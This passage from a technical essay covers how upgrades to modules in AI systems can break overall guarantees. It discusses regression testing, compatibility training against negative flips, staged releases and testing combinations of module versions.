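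A violation rate also depends on the inputs. Suppose the calculation specialist breaks its contract on 5% of search results with footnotes and 0.05% of those without. If 1% of results have footnotes, its overall rate is about 0.1%. If a new search specialist returns footnotes in 20% of its results, that rate rises to 1.04%, even though the calculation specialist has not changed and its inputs still satisfy the contract's assumption. With nine other modules at 0.1%, the guarantee for the whole system falls from 99% to about 98.1%, and the developer will not know unless she measures the rate again. To keep the old estimate, she would need separate limits for each kind of input, or a contract that excludes footnotes.

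Some controls work without complete contracts. If several modules in a self-driving car propose different speeds, the car can always take the lowest. Kästner and colleagues give this as an example of a default rule, which settles conflicts nobody foresaw. This approach is close to what Leveson recommends, because it enforces a limit on the system instead of relying on each module to be right. But each default rule suits one kind of problem, and the lowest speed is not always the safest on a motorway.

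### Tests before and after release

Developers who cannot prove that an upgrade is safe can still check what it breaks with an end-to-end regression test, which reruns the whole system on tasks it used to handle. This catches losses that do not show up in an average. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the 11 agents whose average success rose still failed some tasks they had handled before.

Such tests are less decisive for an agent than for ordinary software because an agent's results vary between runs. Suppose a developer has 200 regression tasks, the system completes each one 99% of the time, and she blocks a release if any task fails. She would block an identical copy of the current system 87% of the time. If she instead runs one task ten times, she will miss a drop in its success rate from 100% to 95% about 60% of the time. Regression tests also can't detect failures on tasks outside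 the set, and those failures usually include the accidents nobody has imagined.

Another method trains the new version of a model to keep the old one's correct answers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flip" for an example that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, anything from none to 15% of the examples may be negative flips. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

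*λ* × Σ (*α* + *β**c*ᵢ) × *D*ᵢ.

Here *D*ᵢ measures how far the new model's output on example *i* differs from the old model's, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The constants *λ*, *α* and *β* set the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore weights differences most heavily where the old model was right. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied a related idea to language models and reduced negative flips by up to 40% in updates such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

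Compatibility training reduces the number of correct answers lost when a module is updated, but the guarantee for coherent systems requires the module to keep all of them. The training protects answers on the kinds of examples in its training data, and it requires knowing which old answers were correct. It also does not help a downstream module that had come to rely on the old version's mistakes.

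In a staged release, developers give the new system to a small share of users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This tests the system on real requests, which no benchmark can fully reproduce. But even if 10,000 trial requests pass without a serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, or 300 a day in a service with a million daily requests. Some trial users may also suffer irreversible harm before the system is withdrawn.

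Some problems appear only at full scale, so smaller trials miss them. In Paliskara and colleagues' budget experiment, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

All these tests apply to one combination of modules. If a system has *n* modules and each comes in *m* versions, there are *m*ⁿ combinations to test. Four modules with five versions each give 625 combinations. Kästner and colleagues use the example of Baidu's self-driving system Apollo, which contained 18 learned models. Two versions of each would give 262,144 combinations.

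Developers can test far fewer combinations if they look only for conflicts between pairs of modules. With 18 modules in two versions each, eight well-chosen combinations include every pair of versions from different modules. These tests can still miss a conflict that occurs only when three particular versions are combined, and developers need to run each combination many times to distinguish a small loss from chance variation.

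Developers can also avoid the problem by releasing one fixed combination of modules at a time. They then have to test only that combination, but a team with a better module must wait for the next joint release. If teams or customers can install new modules whenever they like, someone will eventually run an untested combination.
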